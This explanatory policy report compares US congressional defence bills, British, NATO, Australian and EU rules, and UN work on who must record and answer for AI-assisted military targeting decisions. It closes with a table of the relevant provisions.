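The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the House committee's draft would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons, compared with the 90 days in the president's memorandum. The new policy would need procedures to identify the people responsible for "authorizing, supervising, and terminating" the use of force with autonomous or AI-enabled systems. Because it mentions AI-enabled systems, this requirement could cover strikes that begin with software nominating a target. The draft also separates authorising from supervising, which would help in cases like the Patriot shootdowns.

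The House wording would require a record of approvers' names, while the Senate committee's clause would also preserve some of the information behind their decisions. Recording only names would make it easier to turn an approver into what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for a system's failure despite having had little control over it.

On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on the two bills. It bears the title of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Differences between the chambers remained, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). Negotiators may keep, reword or drop what either chamber proposed, so the June wording is evidence of what the Senate committee wanted but is not final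 law. The act will bind the Pentagon only once both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it.

### Allies and the United Nations

Britain's main rules are also policy. The Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI, in 2024, and staff must follow it, but it is not an act of Parliament. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026), written for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, criticises Britain's plans and objects that the ministry fails to record civilian harm. This failure would weaken even a perfect authorisation record, because an investigator cannot compare what the approver expected with what happened if nobody recorded who was hurt.

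The principles for responsible use of AI that NATO members adopted in 2021 include "explainability and traceability", which means members should be able to understand and review their AI applications, either nationally or through NATO. The principles are a political commitment and give one ally no right to another's logs. In the Australian officer's hypothetical strike, where a partner country's model recommends the target, the partner might therefore hold much of the evidence. Australia's rule on Accountable Officers identifies who must answer for an AI-enabled function, but does not establish what that officer knew about a particular strike.

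No treaty in force specifies what an armed force must log when software helps to choose a target, and the UN expert group's September 2026 report on autonomous weapons does not bind states. Inspectors under the glass-box scheme could not demand anything until such a treaty was in force. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk civilian systems to generate logs automatically, and companies must generally keep those logs for at least six months, but the Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

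The table lists the provisions that come closest to imposing a duty to keep or report records. Entries for the Senate committee refer to its June text.

| Provision | Status | Who must record or report what | For how long or how often | Who may inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Traceable" principle, 2020 | US policy | Developers document methods, data sources and design | No period set | Relevant Pentagon staff |
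| Defence act for 2024 | US law | The Pentagon reports changes to Directive 3000.09 and the reasons | Within 30 days of a change | Congressional defence committees |
| Defence act for 2025 | US law | The Pentagon reports approvals and deployments of lethal autonomous weapons | Yearly until the end of 2029 | Congressional defence committees |
| Defence act for 2026 | US law | The Pentagon reports each waiver of the directive | Within 30 days of a waiver | Congressional defence committees, in an unclassified notice |
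| Kelly's bill, records clause | Proposal | The Secretary ensures that systems record relevant target data, decision logic and operator actions | No period set | No outside access |
| Kelly's bill, repository | Proposal | The Pentagon collects reports of failures and near misses | Briefings at least twice a year | Congressional defence committees, in classified briefings |
| Senate committee's bill, section 1647 | Proposal | As in Kelly's records clause, without "relevant" and with exemptions | No period set | No outside access |
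| Senate committee's bill, section 1653 | Proposal | The Pentagon ensures that reviews can identify the responsible decision-makers | No period set | After-action reviewers |
| NATO's traceability principle | Political commitment | Members keep AI applications open to review | No period set | National or NATO reviewers |
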